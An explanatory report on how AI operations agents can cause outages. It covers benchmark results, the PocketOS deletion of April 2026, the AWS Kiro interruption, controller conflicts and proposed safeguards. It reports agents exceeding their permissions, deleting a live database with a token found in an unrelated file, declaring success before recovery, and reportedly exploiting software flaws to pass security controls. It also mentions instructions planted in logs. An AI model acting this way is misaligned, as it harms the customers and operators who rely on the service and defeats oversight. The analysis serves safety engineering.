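Agents carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 trials but still failed 672 of them. About half of the failures happened because the agent declared success before the service had recovered, often leaving a backlog or duplicated records. Nearly all the others were failed safety checks, in many cases because the agent had kept adjusting settings that were already right.

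In 448 of the 3,000 trials (15%), the agent made a change it had no permission to make. More than half of these changes affected a part of the system other than the one with the fault. How often this happens matters more for containment than the overall pass rate, because a change elsewhere can start a second outage, while a failed repair may only leave the first one unresolved.

Few of these studies compare agents with people. In one that does, DBA-Bench (Fu and colleagues, July 2026), human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system 17.9%. Evidence is also more limited for network equipment than for cloud software. The network benchmark by Wang and colleagues does not test repairs, and FaulT-Bench grades the agent's written recommendation. OperAID checks repairs on a live 5G core network but has only three tasks.

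### Several faults at once

Most benchmarks give an agent one incident and wait for the agent to finish. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any moment. The agent received alerts every two minutes and had to work out which ones were related. The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes.

An agent earned a third of a point for each fault whose alerts it grouped correctly, another third if it then found the cause, and the last third if it then repaired the fault. In September 2026 the best method scored 41.3 out of 100. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. A rule-based program with no language model reached that repair rate and came second overall.

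Some agents made the service worse. When they used the model Kimi K2.5, four of the methods left 24% to 50% more traffic slow or failing than in a run where nobody intervened. The same four reduced the damage when they used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result reflects particular combinations of model and method more than agents in general.

The test was deliberately harsher than a normal hour in production, and a correct repair received no credit if it came after the fault had expired. The test also used only cheap models, on a budget of under $8 per run. Stronger models would probably do better, but nobody has yet published their scores on this test. Overlapping faults are worth testing because they are normal during a cascading failure.

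### Recovering from a bad change

Some of the faults in SRE-Marathon were bad changes, and the right response was to roll them back. In one case, a service received a faulty software version. An agent that combined conventional alert grouping with a language model identified the bad version and restored the earlier one about three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered.

In another run with the same kind of fault, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried two configuration changes that did not help and a patch that the policy software rejected before it attempted the rollback. By then the fault had only two minutes left to run, too little time for the repair to take effect.

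In these cases, agents reversed a change that someone else had made. Recovering from their own mistakes is different, because an agent that has misread the situation may also misjudge the result of its repair. Stratus can undo a failed attempt and try another, and Clark and colleagues credit this for its high repair rate. However, the test measured the final state of the system and not the harm done by failed attempts, which customers would also have experienced in a live network.

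### The Azure deployment

Malik's June 2026 account of Microsoft Azure's networking system gives much better figures than the benchmarks. After several months of gradual deployment, the system resolved more than 90% of incidents involving well-understood faults without human help. Repairs that had taken hours took minutes. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and none of those visibly affected customers. The system rolled back a small percentage of its attempts, all of which recovered within the set time.

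These results come from a real network serving millions of customers, which no benchmark can match. They are plausible because the system leaves unfamiliar incidents to engineers. It is allowed to handle a type of incident only after performing well on it, so the 90% figure partly reflects that selection.

But Malik leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the safety claims:

- **Raw counts:** The paper does not give the number of incidents, repairs or rollbacks. An absence of customer harm means little after 200 repairs and much more after 200,000.
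- **The denominator:** "Cases" could mean all incidents, all repairs or all false alarms, and 5% of each would be a different number.
- **A comparison group:** Engineers may have been slower partly because they handled harder incidents. A fair comparison would assign similar incidents to engineers and to the system over the same period.
- **A definition of harm:** A repair may use up spare capacity without any customer noticing, and so leave the network less able to survive the next fault.

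### Common faults and rare ones

A high average can hide complete failure on rare faults. Suppose 99% of an operator's incidents are familiar, and an agent resolves 92% of those but none of the remaining 1%. It still resolves about 91% of all incidents. Resolving every rare incident would raise that average by only one percentage point, even though a single one might cause more harm than all the other incidents together.

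Large cascades tend to begin in that small remainder, because they usually need an uncommon combination of conditions. The US air traffic failure of November 2026 involved a damaged fibre line, a new router and a forced installation. An agent could handle thousands of ordinary router faults without encountering that combination.

For SREGym, Clark and colleagues wrote 13 problems with kinds of failure missing from the older benchmarks, such as disk errors and faults that interact. Stratus got both diagnosis and repair right in 64% of runs on the older problems, but in only 18% on the new ones. Claude Code's rate fell from 61% to 28%, and that of OpenAI's Codex from 58% to 15%.

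One of these problems reproduces a flood of retries. The application gives up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and may retry 30 times. While it is handling 3,000 requests a second, a brief shortage of computing power makes requests time out, and the retries keep it overloaded after the shortage ends. The agents noticed the bad retry settings, but on problems of this type none identified both conditions that interacted to sustain the overload. On the disk problem, no run of Stratus or Claude Code proposed examining the disk.

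The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample was small, with only thirteen problems and three attempts per agent at each. Claude Code did better on these problems with background noise, at 49%, probably by chance. Newer models may have narrowed the drop.

Unnecessary repairs are a related problem. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 5% are unnecessary, it makes 50 needless changes daily, or more than 18,000 a year. Nearly all may be harmless, but a normally harmless change can bring down the whole group if one part has already failed, as with the five power lines described earlier.

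Suppose a network spends 1% of its time in such a weakened state. If the 50 needless changes happen at random times, one will occur while the network is weakened every two days on average. The real rate could well be higher, because agents act in response to alarms, and alarms are most common when something has already failed. Azure's system checks for spare capacity before it acts, which should block many of the dangerous changes. Malik does not report how many of the unnecessary repairs happened while the network was already short of spare capacity.

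## How an agent's mistake becomes a service outage

Most mistaken changes never cause an outage, because a check stops them or the network has enough spare capacity to absorb them. When a mistake reaches customers, it is usually because misleading evidence led the agent to a wrong diagnosis, and the agent then took a harmful action that its credentials permitted. The damage can spread to anything that relies on the affected equipment, and it lasts longer if engineers have lost the means to repair it.

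### From evidence to outage

Suppose two routers, A and B, normally share all the traffic for a town. Engineers took B out of service last night, but nobody updated the inventory, the database that lists which equipment is working. Router A now receives all the traffic and has begun to drop some of it, which sets off an alarm that goes to an operations agent.

The inventory still lists B as working, so the agent starts with wrong information about B. Querying B directly would correct it. Stale information has already contributed to a real outage. In March 2026, Amazon reviewed several failures of its shopping site. It acknowledged that in one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. A read-only tool may therefore contribute to an outage if people act on its answers.

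An agent may also lack evidence because a monitoring system has stopped recording, or it may rely on evidence that an attacker has manipulated. Logs and customer tickets often contain text from outsiders, who could use it to report a false fault or plant an instruction for the model to follow. The agent can guard against this by confirming the fault with a source outsiders cannot write to, such as the router's own counters.

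In the example, the agent concludes that A has a software fault, when A is overloaded. The traffic counters would distinguish the two, because an overloaded router carries far more traffic than usual. The agent would catch the mistake here if it had to test its explanation before proposing a repair.

The usual remedy for the supposed fault is to restart A. This would normally be safe because B would carry the town's traffic for a few minutes, but tonight it would disconnect the town. The agent could also act too broadly, for example by restarting every router of the same model. Checking for spare capacity just before the change would reveal the bad timing, and limiting the agent to one device at a time would reduce the harm from an overly broad action.

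However, the capacity check must measure B directly. If it reads the same inventory as the agent, it will approve the restart. Three independent checks that each miss one bad change in ten would together miss only one in a thousand, but if they share a database, a single stale entry can cause all three to miss the same bad change.

The agent can restart A only if its credentials allow it. Read-only access would prevent the restart, as would software that blocks any restart a person hasn't approved. An instruction in the model's prompt gives much weaker protection because the model may not follow it.

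Once A goes down, the town's mobile masts and payment terminals lose their connection. A second route that avoids both routers would keep them working. The engineers' own remote connection to the site may also run through A, in which case someone has to drive there if A does not restart properly. A separate management connection would make the trip unnecessary.

In January 2023, an ordinary command to one router disrupted Microsoft's whole wide-area network. The router sent messages to all the others, which could not forward traffic correctly while they recalculated their routes. According to ZDNET's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage?*, the disruption also paused the automated systems that find and remove unhealthy devices. Some paths kept losing data until engineers restarted those systems by hand.

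### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS was using it to write software rather than to run a network, but it could reach live infrastructure in the same way as an operations agent.

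The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the next day. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database.

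Railway kept each volume's backups in the volume itself, so Crane believed they were gone too. He restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived at rental businesses to collect cars, and the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's account confirms the central facts but not that the backups were permanently lost. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

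| Point | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted the live volume with one request | Crane and Abdelwahab |
| It used a token it had found, which gave access to the whole account | Both |
| Nobody had asked it to delete a database | Both |
| It was working in staging and trying to fix mismatched credentials | Crane only |
| The deletion took nine seconds | Crane only |
| The project's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unasked | Crane only |
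| Rental businesses lost three months of bookings until the recovery | Crane only |
| The backups were gone for good | Crane at first; the recovery disproved it |

Crane also asked the agent why it had acted. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked. The reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for its actions whether or not that explanation is true.

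Ordinary controls could have prevented the loss. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, although Abdelwahab concedes that its process made the broadest tokens the easiest to create. Its dashboard also gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, apparently through the API. In the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a staff member told that customer that such deletions were permanent.

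After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the change as protection against runaway scripts and overeager agents. The delay works even if the model misbehaves, so it is a stronger safeguard than the written rules Crane had given the agent.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected Cost Explorer, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times and Amazon have given different explanations for the interruption.

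The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. According to the summary, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and those engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required. Employees also described another incident involving Amazon Q Developer.

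Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about it. It also argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told reporters that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, according to The Decoder.

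Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved but called its involvement a coincidence, and its public reply did not address the reported deletion. Both accounts could be true, since Kiro may have chosen a drastic action and the role may have allowed it to carry it out.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If the role was at fault, narrower permissions should prevent a repeat by any person or agent using them. If Kiro's choice was at fault, narrower permissions would limit the damage, but the agent could still choose badly among the actions left to it. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but that does not show that one would have, so the agent's judgement still matters.

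Amazon later required a colleague's review for access to production systems. The new rule suggests that Amazon thought correcting one role was not enough. The Decoder considers the rule hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error, but that seems too strong, because companies also add reviews after purely human mistakes.

### How agents' errors differ from people's

An agent can finish a harmful action before anyone notices it. In Crane's case, the action took nine seconds, which left no time to intervene, so only a control already in place could have helped.

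Agents may also repeat or compound a mistake. Abdelwahab argues that a person who realises something has gone wrong stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) describes how this could lead to a long outage. In his scenario, a company lets agents respond first to every incident, which works well until they face one they cannot handle and their attempted repairs make it worse. The people who step in then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

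Hochstein's prediction has some support from the SRE-Marathon tests, in which several agents left the service worse off than if they had done nothing. Hochstein was responding to Boris Tane, a software engineer who has founded a company on the idea that agents should respond first and call a person only when stuck. That approach depends on agents recognising when they are stuck, but in the Incident-Arena tests they often declared success before the service had recovered.

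Copies of one model can make the same mistake in many places at once. Suppose the same ambiguous alarm appears at 20 sites, and whoever responds has a 5% chance of choosing a harmful restart. Twenty engineers who decide independently will make one such mistake on average, and the chance that five or more make it is about 0.3%. Twenty copies of a model that always make the same choice will also average one mistake, but they have a 5% chance of carrying out the harmful restart at all 20 sites, so they are much more likely to cause a regional outage.

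Copies of the same model vary somewhat, because their output is partly random and they see different local evidence. Engineers who share training and procedures are not fully independent either. Still, a second copy of a model is a poor reviewer of the first. Neither the PocketOS nor the AWS incident provides evidence about this risk of shared errors, because each involved only one agent's actions.

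An agent also has little information about the consequences of an action beyond the data it receives. Abdelwahab writes that agents have "no real sense of blast radius". A person knows that a live system matters more than a test copy, even if the software treats the two alike. An engineer may also know that a hospital depends on a particular link, although no database records it. Operators can add such facts to the agent's data, but someone must first notice they are missing.

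More capable agents will not necessarily be easier to predict. Hochstein points to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their assigned goals by using previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls. No one would expect a colleague to do that. A control designed around typical human mistakes may therefore miss some of what an agent does.

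### Scripts and people cause outages too

Earlier outages support Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the Cost Explorer interruption. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services, doing far more harm than the interruption involving Kiro. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

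Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces the first, on 18 November, to an automatic update of its bot-detection system. The second, on 5 December, began with an urgent change meant to protect customers from a newly found security flaw, and affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare had sent both changes to data centres in hundreds of cities at once. It has since promised to roll out such changes gradually and to remove circular dependencies from its emergency access, so that engineers can repair a broken system without relying on it.

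People can also misjudge the reach of a change, as transport officials did before the US air traffic failure. Companies that lack narrow credentials, gradual changes and independent repair routes already have outages, so these controls are worth having even where no AI is used.

It is unclear whether agents make outages more common. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. But an internal note for its March 2026 review listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the outages under review involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It has not published the error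 rates that would answer the question.

AI agents could cause more outages than engineers even at the same error rate, because they can make more changes. If engineers make 100 changes a day and one change in 10,000 causes an outage, they will cause an outage about every 100 days. At the same error rate, agents that make 5,000 changes a day will cause one about every two days. To keep outages from increasing, operators would need agents that are 50 times as reliable per change, or controls that catch most of the additional mistakes.

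### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026, which led to a public argument about whether AI was responsible. Apart from the air traffic failure, Los Angeles Times' *It's not fine* and HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* report these explanations:

| Organisation | Date | Cause it gave |
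|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | A dormant software defect that appeared under certain loads |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | An internal software bug |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | An unspecified technical issue |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Degradation during scheduled maintenance |

None of them blamed an AI agent. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause in its post-incident report, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

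Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that AI can also cause outages less directly. He argued that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies and agencies must rush to install many fixes, some of which break things. Warner's office linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages, according to Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*.

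Operators are under pressure to patch. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security firm Qualys reported in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of another security company, told the newspaper that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

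Warner's explanation has the best support for the NSA outage, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed to patching after an October alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The evidence for the banks is mixed. Forlini cites a report that bank chief executives had blamed AI-driven patches in conversations with Congress. But JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug, which may or may not have come from a patch, and its regulator called the outage "an isolated incident", according to Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026).

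The Microsoft outage, the largest of the group, fits this pattern poorly. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that the defect was in a fix Microsoft first deployed in July. The company rolled it out worldwide over several weeks and saw no problem for more than three months. Its tests had used different traffic and less powerful machines.

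About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging service, onto the gateway that also served email. The move was routine, and no AI agent made it. Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was already offline. Microsoft considered that loss manageable by itself, but combined with the additional traffic it triggered the defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

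It is also unclear whether that week was unusual. Rob Karas, an official at CISA, compared its outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them "up a little bit" but not significantly, according to MeriTalk (2026). But users in the United States sent the outage-tracking site Downdetector 6.4 million reports in seven days, four times the usual number, according to UA.News' *In the US, Downdetector recorded 6.4 million outage reports in a week*.

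These figures are compatible, because Karas counted outages and Downdetector counts complaints. Microsoft's failure alone produced nearly 3.9 million of the 6.4 million complaints. Mark Giles, the research director at Downdetector's parent company, thought the timing was probably a coincidence and said the site's data could neither confirm nor refute the patching explanation. Karas's comparison cannot test it either, because the total could stay steady even if hurried patches caused more outages, provided other causes became less common. A count of outages also does not show how much harm each one did.

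*The Internet Brief #2* (João, 2026) notes that AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare all had major outages within a month in late 2025, but acknowledges that hurried patching caused some of the November 2026 failures.

Even where Warner is right, AI contributed by finding flaws, and no available account shows an operations agent installing the fixes. Slower patching would also be risky, because attackers can study a published fix to learn which flaw it closes. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update, and expects the disruption to ease once companies repair the underlying flaws.

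## What happens when several automated controllers act on one network

A network can fail even when every controller on it works as designed. Two controllers may keep changing the same setting, or rely on the same spare capacity. A controller may also act on a check that was correct a minute ago but no longer is. Mobile networks can run separate software for saving energy, balancing load and protecting service quality. Each operations agent with write access adds another controller.

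### A cell that closes while users are moving onto it

Operators build mobile networks for their busiest hours, so many cells carry little traffic the rest of the time. *Quantifying the Energy-Saving and QoS Trade-Off in Traffic Offloading* (2026) reports that, in a week of data from real 4G and 5G cells, 64 of the cells, about a third, could have stayed off all week. The calculation sets no minimum service quality, so this is an upper limit, but it helps explain the appeal of software that switches cells off.

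Suppose cells A, B and C stand in a row and can each serve 100 users. Phones near A can also reach B, but not C. Two controllers manage the cells:

- The energy-saving controller switches off a cell that has fewer than 20 users if its neighbour has room for them. The command takes effect after 30 seconds.
- The load-balancing controller moves users from a cell with more than 80 users to a neighbour with fewer than 50.

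| Time | Action | Check it passed | Users on A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Energy-saving controller orders A to switch off | A has 10 users and B has room for 15 | 10, 85, 95 |
| 10 s | Load balancer moves 40 users from B to A | B has 85 users and A has 10 | 50, 45, 95 |
| 20 s | Load balancer moves 30 users from C to B | C has 95 users and B has 45 | 50, 75, 65 |
| 30 s | A switches off | None since 0 s | 0, 100, 65 |

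When A switches off, its 50 users try to join B, which has room for only 25, so the other 25 lose service. C has room for them, but their phones cannot reach it. The load balancer does not move anyone from B to C, because C already has more than 50 users.

Both controllers followed their rules. Recounting cell A's users just before the switch-off would have prevented the failure, as would a shared record showing that A was about to close. Software that checks only for two commands to the same setting would have missed the problem, because one controller changed the cell's power and the other changed which cell each phone used.

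### Conflicts between radio applications

Engineers have studied such conflicts most closely in O-RAN, a set of open standards that lets an operator run control applications from different companies on one radio network. The fastest of these applications, called xApps, adjust the network at intervals of between 10 milliseconds and one second. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the standards, distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

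- **Direct:** two applications set the same parameter.
- **Indirect:** they set different parameters that affect each other or the same part of the network, as in the example of cell A.
- **Implicit:** their decisions interfere in some less obvious way, which makes the conflict hardest to detect.

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, created a direct conflict between two xApps on a working 5G base station. The station divided its capacity between two slices, one for priority users and one for everyone else. Every ten seconds, one xApp set the slices' shares based partly on the number of users in each, and the other split the capacity evenly.

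With one phone in each slice, both formulas give 50%, so a test with only two phones would not have revealed the conflict between the xApps. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first formula gave that slice 58% and the second still gave it 50%. Download speeds began to swing, in one run by more than a factor of two.

The researchers then added software that rejected the second xApp's command whenever it conflicted with the first's. Speed varied 78% less in ten runs with this rule than in ten without it, and average speed was no lower.

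A priority rule requires someone to decide which goal matters more. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024) simulated a conflict over transmission power between an energy-saving xApp and one that keeps moving phones connected. Prioritising the energy-saving xApp saved more energy, while prioritising the other reduced link failures and unnecessary switches between cells.

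Without such a rule, timing can settle the matter. Two xApps that act equally often may cause oscillation, according to Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, but if one acts much more often, its settings prevail. They estimate each application's influence as

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/τⱼ)

where τᵢ is the time between application i's commands, and the sum covers all the applications that set the parameter. If one acts every 0.1 seconds and another every 5 seconds, the faster one has 98% of the influence, however unimportant its purpose.

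Brach del Prever and colleagues use these weights to predict, from separate tests of two xApps, how the two will perform together. They report accurate predictions on a network emulator for an energy-saving xApp and one that maximises data speed. The method assumes that neither xApp changes its behaviour much in response to the other. This assumption may not hold for an operations agent, which can notice that something has reversed its change and try a different one.

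An indirect conflict can also defeat a safeguard that works for a single controller. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (October 2026), Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues tested an xApp that capped the capacity of three slices and never let the caps total more than 100%. A second xApp guaranteed one phone in each slice 40% of the cell's capacity. The three guarantees totaled 120%, more than the cell could provide, even though the first xApp had kept to its limit.

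In a 17-minute run, their detector logged 147 guarantees that exceeded a slice's cap, 49 cases in which the guarantees together exceeded the cell's capacity, and 11 episodes of oscillation. The first two counts mostly reflect the length of the run. The researchers had built those two kinds of conflict into the test, since no cap could rise above 39%, and the detector ignored repeats of the same conflict for 20 seconds. None of the counts shows how common such conflicts would be in practice.

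The detector compared the xApps' commands without checking whether the radio carried them out. During a busy part of the run, slices exceeded their caps in 39% of the readings because the base station treated the caps as relative shares instead of firm limits. Such a detector may report a conflict that doesn't affect customers, and an operator may rely on a limit that the equipment doesn't enforce.

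Even a single controller can oscillate. The slicing xApp takes back a quarter of a slice's share if the slice uses less than half of it. Suppose a slice has 33% of the cell's capacity and uses 15%. That is 45% of its share, so the xApp cuts the share to about 25%. Usage is now 61% of the smaller share, which would justify restoring the original share and starting the cycle again. Sinha and colleagues avoided this by always measuring usage against the original share.

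### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 arose from two copies of the same program updating the same DNS records, which translate names into the numerical addresses that computers use to connect. No language model was involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to conventional automation that maintains these records for DynamoDB, Amazon's database service.

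A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan listing which servers each name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans independently, so that updates could continue if one copy failed. The outage then developed as follows:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
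2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the record for DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start.
4. The other Enactor ran its clean-up routine, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use.
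5. This removed every numerical address from the record and left the system in a state that blocked further automatic updates. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

Each step made sense on its own. The Enactor did check the plan's age, and old plans normally need deleting. Running several Enactors protected the system if one was lost, but it also made this collision possible.

The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers had problems until 2:20 p.m., largely because other automated systems had trouble recovering. The software that manages Amazon's rental servers had lost its leases, the temporary registrations that let it control each physical machine. It tried to renew them all, but the attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers, who had no established procedure for this, limited new work and restarted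 parts of the system.

Later, new servers came into service before their network settings arrived. Their health checks alternately failed and passed, so the software kept removing working equipment and putting it back. The extra checking overloaded the health-check system and triggered an automatic failover, which removed more capacity. Connection errors stopped after engineers disabled the failover at 9:36 a.m.

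AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

An agent's permissions can become outdated, just as the Enactor's check did. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with five partner agencies including CISA, warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up. In such systems, an attacker may be able to use an approval that should no longer apply.

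### Deciding whether an action is still acceptable

Engineers can test a change on a digital twin, a software model of the network updated with live data. Belter and Głąbowski point out that a twin can predict what an action will probably do, but that this prediction alone is not enough to decide whether the network should allow the action now. In the example of cell A, a simulation run at 0 seconds would have correctly predicted that B could take A's ten users, but by 30 seconds A had 50 users.

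They propose placing a layer of software between the controllers and the network to keep checking decisions until they take effect. It would record each decision as

d = (a, α, δ)

where a is the action, α is the set of assumptions that make it acceptable, and δ is the set of resources, limits and other controllers it depends on. For cell A, the action is to switch it off. The assumptions are that A has fewer than 20 users and that B has room for them. The dependencies include the load balancer, which can change both numbers.

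At any time t, the layer would apply this test:

Valid(d, t) = State(t) ⊨ α ∧ Dependencies(t) ≈ δ

The first part requires the network's current state to satisfy the assumptions, and the second requires the dependencies to stay within acceptable limits. The decision to switch off A passes at 0 seconds and fails from 10 seconds onward.

When a decision fails the test, the layer could modify, delay or reject the action, or reverse it if it has already happened. In Belter and Głąbowski's example, a controller is about to switch off a carrier, one of the radio channels a cell uses, when another controller predicts more traffic. The layer reduces the carrier's power instead, which saves some energy and keeps the carrier available. The layer's choice would depend on which controller has priority, how much harm the conflict could do, whether the action can be reversed and how much time is left.

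The same test could have prevented the AWS outage if the delayed Enactor had recorded its assumption that no newer plan was in force and checked it before every update. The check and the update would have to be a single step, because otherwise another Enactor could apply a newer plan between them.

A neural network or language model does not supply a reliable list of its assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski suggest assembling one from the operator's rules, the state of the network when the model made its decision, tools that estimate which inputs mattered, and the results of earlier decisions. If the list is incomplete, the layer would initially accept the decision only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Because conditions on a busy network change constantly, a strict version of this rule might block many useful actions, while a looser one might miss an important change.

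The checks must also be fast, because deciding, checking and acting must all fit within one control cycle, which for an xApp may last only 10 milliseconds. The proposed layer would run simple checks before each action and deeper analysis in the background. It would compare only controllers that share a dependency, because comparing every pair would soon become impractical, with 45 pairs for 10 controllers and 4,950 for 100.

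The idea extends the Simplex design, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one when safety is at risk. Belter and Głąbowski present an initial model and have not tested it on a network. It is still unclear how much delay the model would add, how many assumptions it would miss, and how it should choose between two equally important controllers.

### Errors that pass between agents

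When several agents share a task, one agent uses another's output as evidence. In Microsoft Azure's system, for example, if the intake agent misclassifies an incident, the planning agent may reason well and still draft a bad repair.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical scenario in which this could escalate. Agents for planning, retrieving information and carrying out actions delegate work to one another with little checking. A small coordination flaw makes them plan repeatedly and pass on unclear tasks, until the extra messages and tool calls strain the system. Some parts fail, and agents begin to produce false information that others accept. One agent then chooses a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions to the rest and exposes sensitive data. The scenario does not show how likely such a failure is.

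Experiments on how errors spread have given conflicting results. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents by giving one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice. Some of these teams included agents whose job was to review the others' work.

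How far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, an error that began with the coordinator reached the whole team. When it began with an ordinary worker, it reached about 10% of the team in one framework and 16% in the other.

Xie and colleagues model this much as epidemiologists model an infection. An error tends to spread at first if

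βρ(A) > δ

where β is the chance that an agent adopts an error from a message, ρ(A) measures how strongly the pattern of connections can amplify it, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. (This δ has nothing to do with the dependencies in Belter and Głąbowski's model.) In the main version of their model, the best fit put δ between 0 and 2.5% per round, so agents almost never corrected themselves.

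These results probably overstate the danger from an ordinary mistake. The researchers put the notice in the agent's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow. In most of their other tests, a false claim inserted plainly into an ordinary message did not affect the final result.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors usually shrank as each agent in a chain revised the previous answers. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on general subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27. About 55% of the tracked changes corrected or weakened a false claim, and 7% made one worse.

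But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, partly because later agents removed or wrongly "corrected" true statements. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 always went first and a Llama model always went third, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect differences between the models rather than the benefit of review by later agents.

Effective checking can make failures much less likely. Suppose five agents each handle part of a task, each has an independent 5% chance of making an error, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. Without checks, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If a coordinator catches 80% of the errors, the chance falls to about 5%, the same as for one unchecked agent. The benefit would be smaller if the coordinator tended to miss the kinds of errors the agents make.

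*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses a similar model and quotes measurements from earlier work, in which errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 under a central coordinator. However, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks and found that error amplification did not significantly predict performance.

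None of these experiments involved agents repairing a live network, where one agent can test another's claim by measuring the equipment.

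## Limiting what an agent may do through written policy

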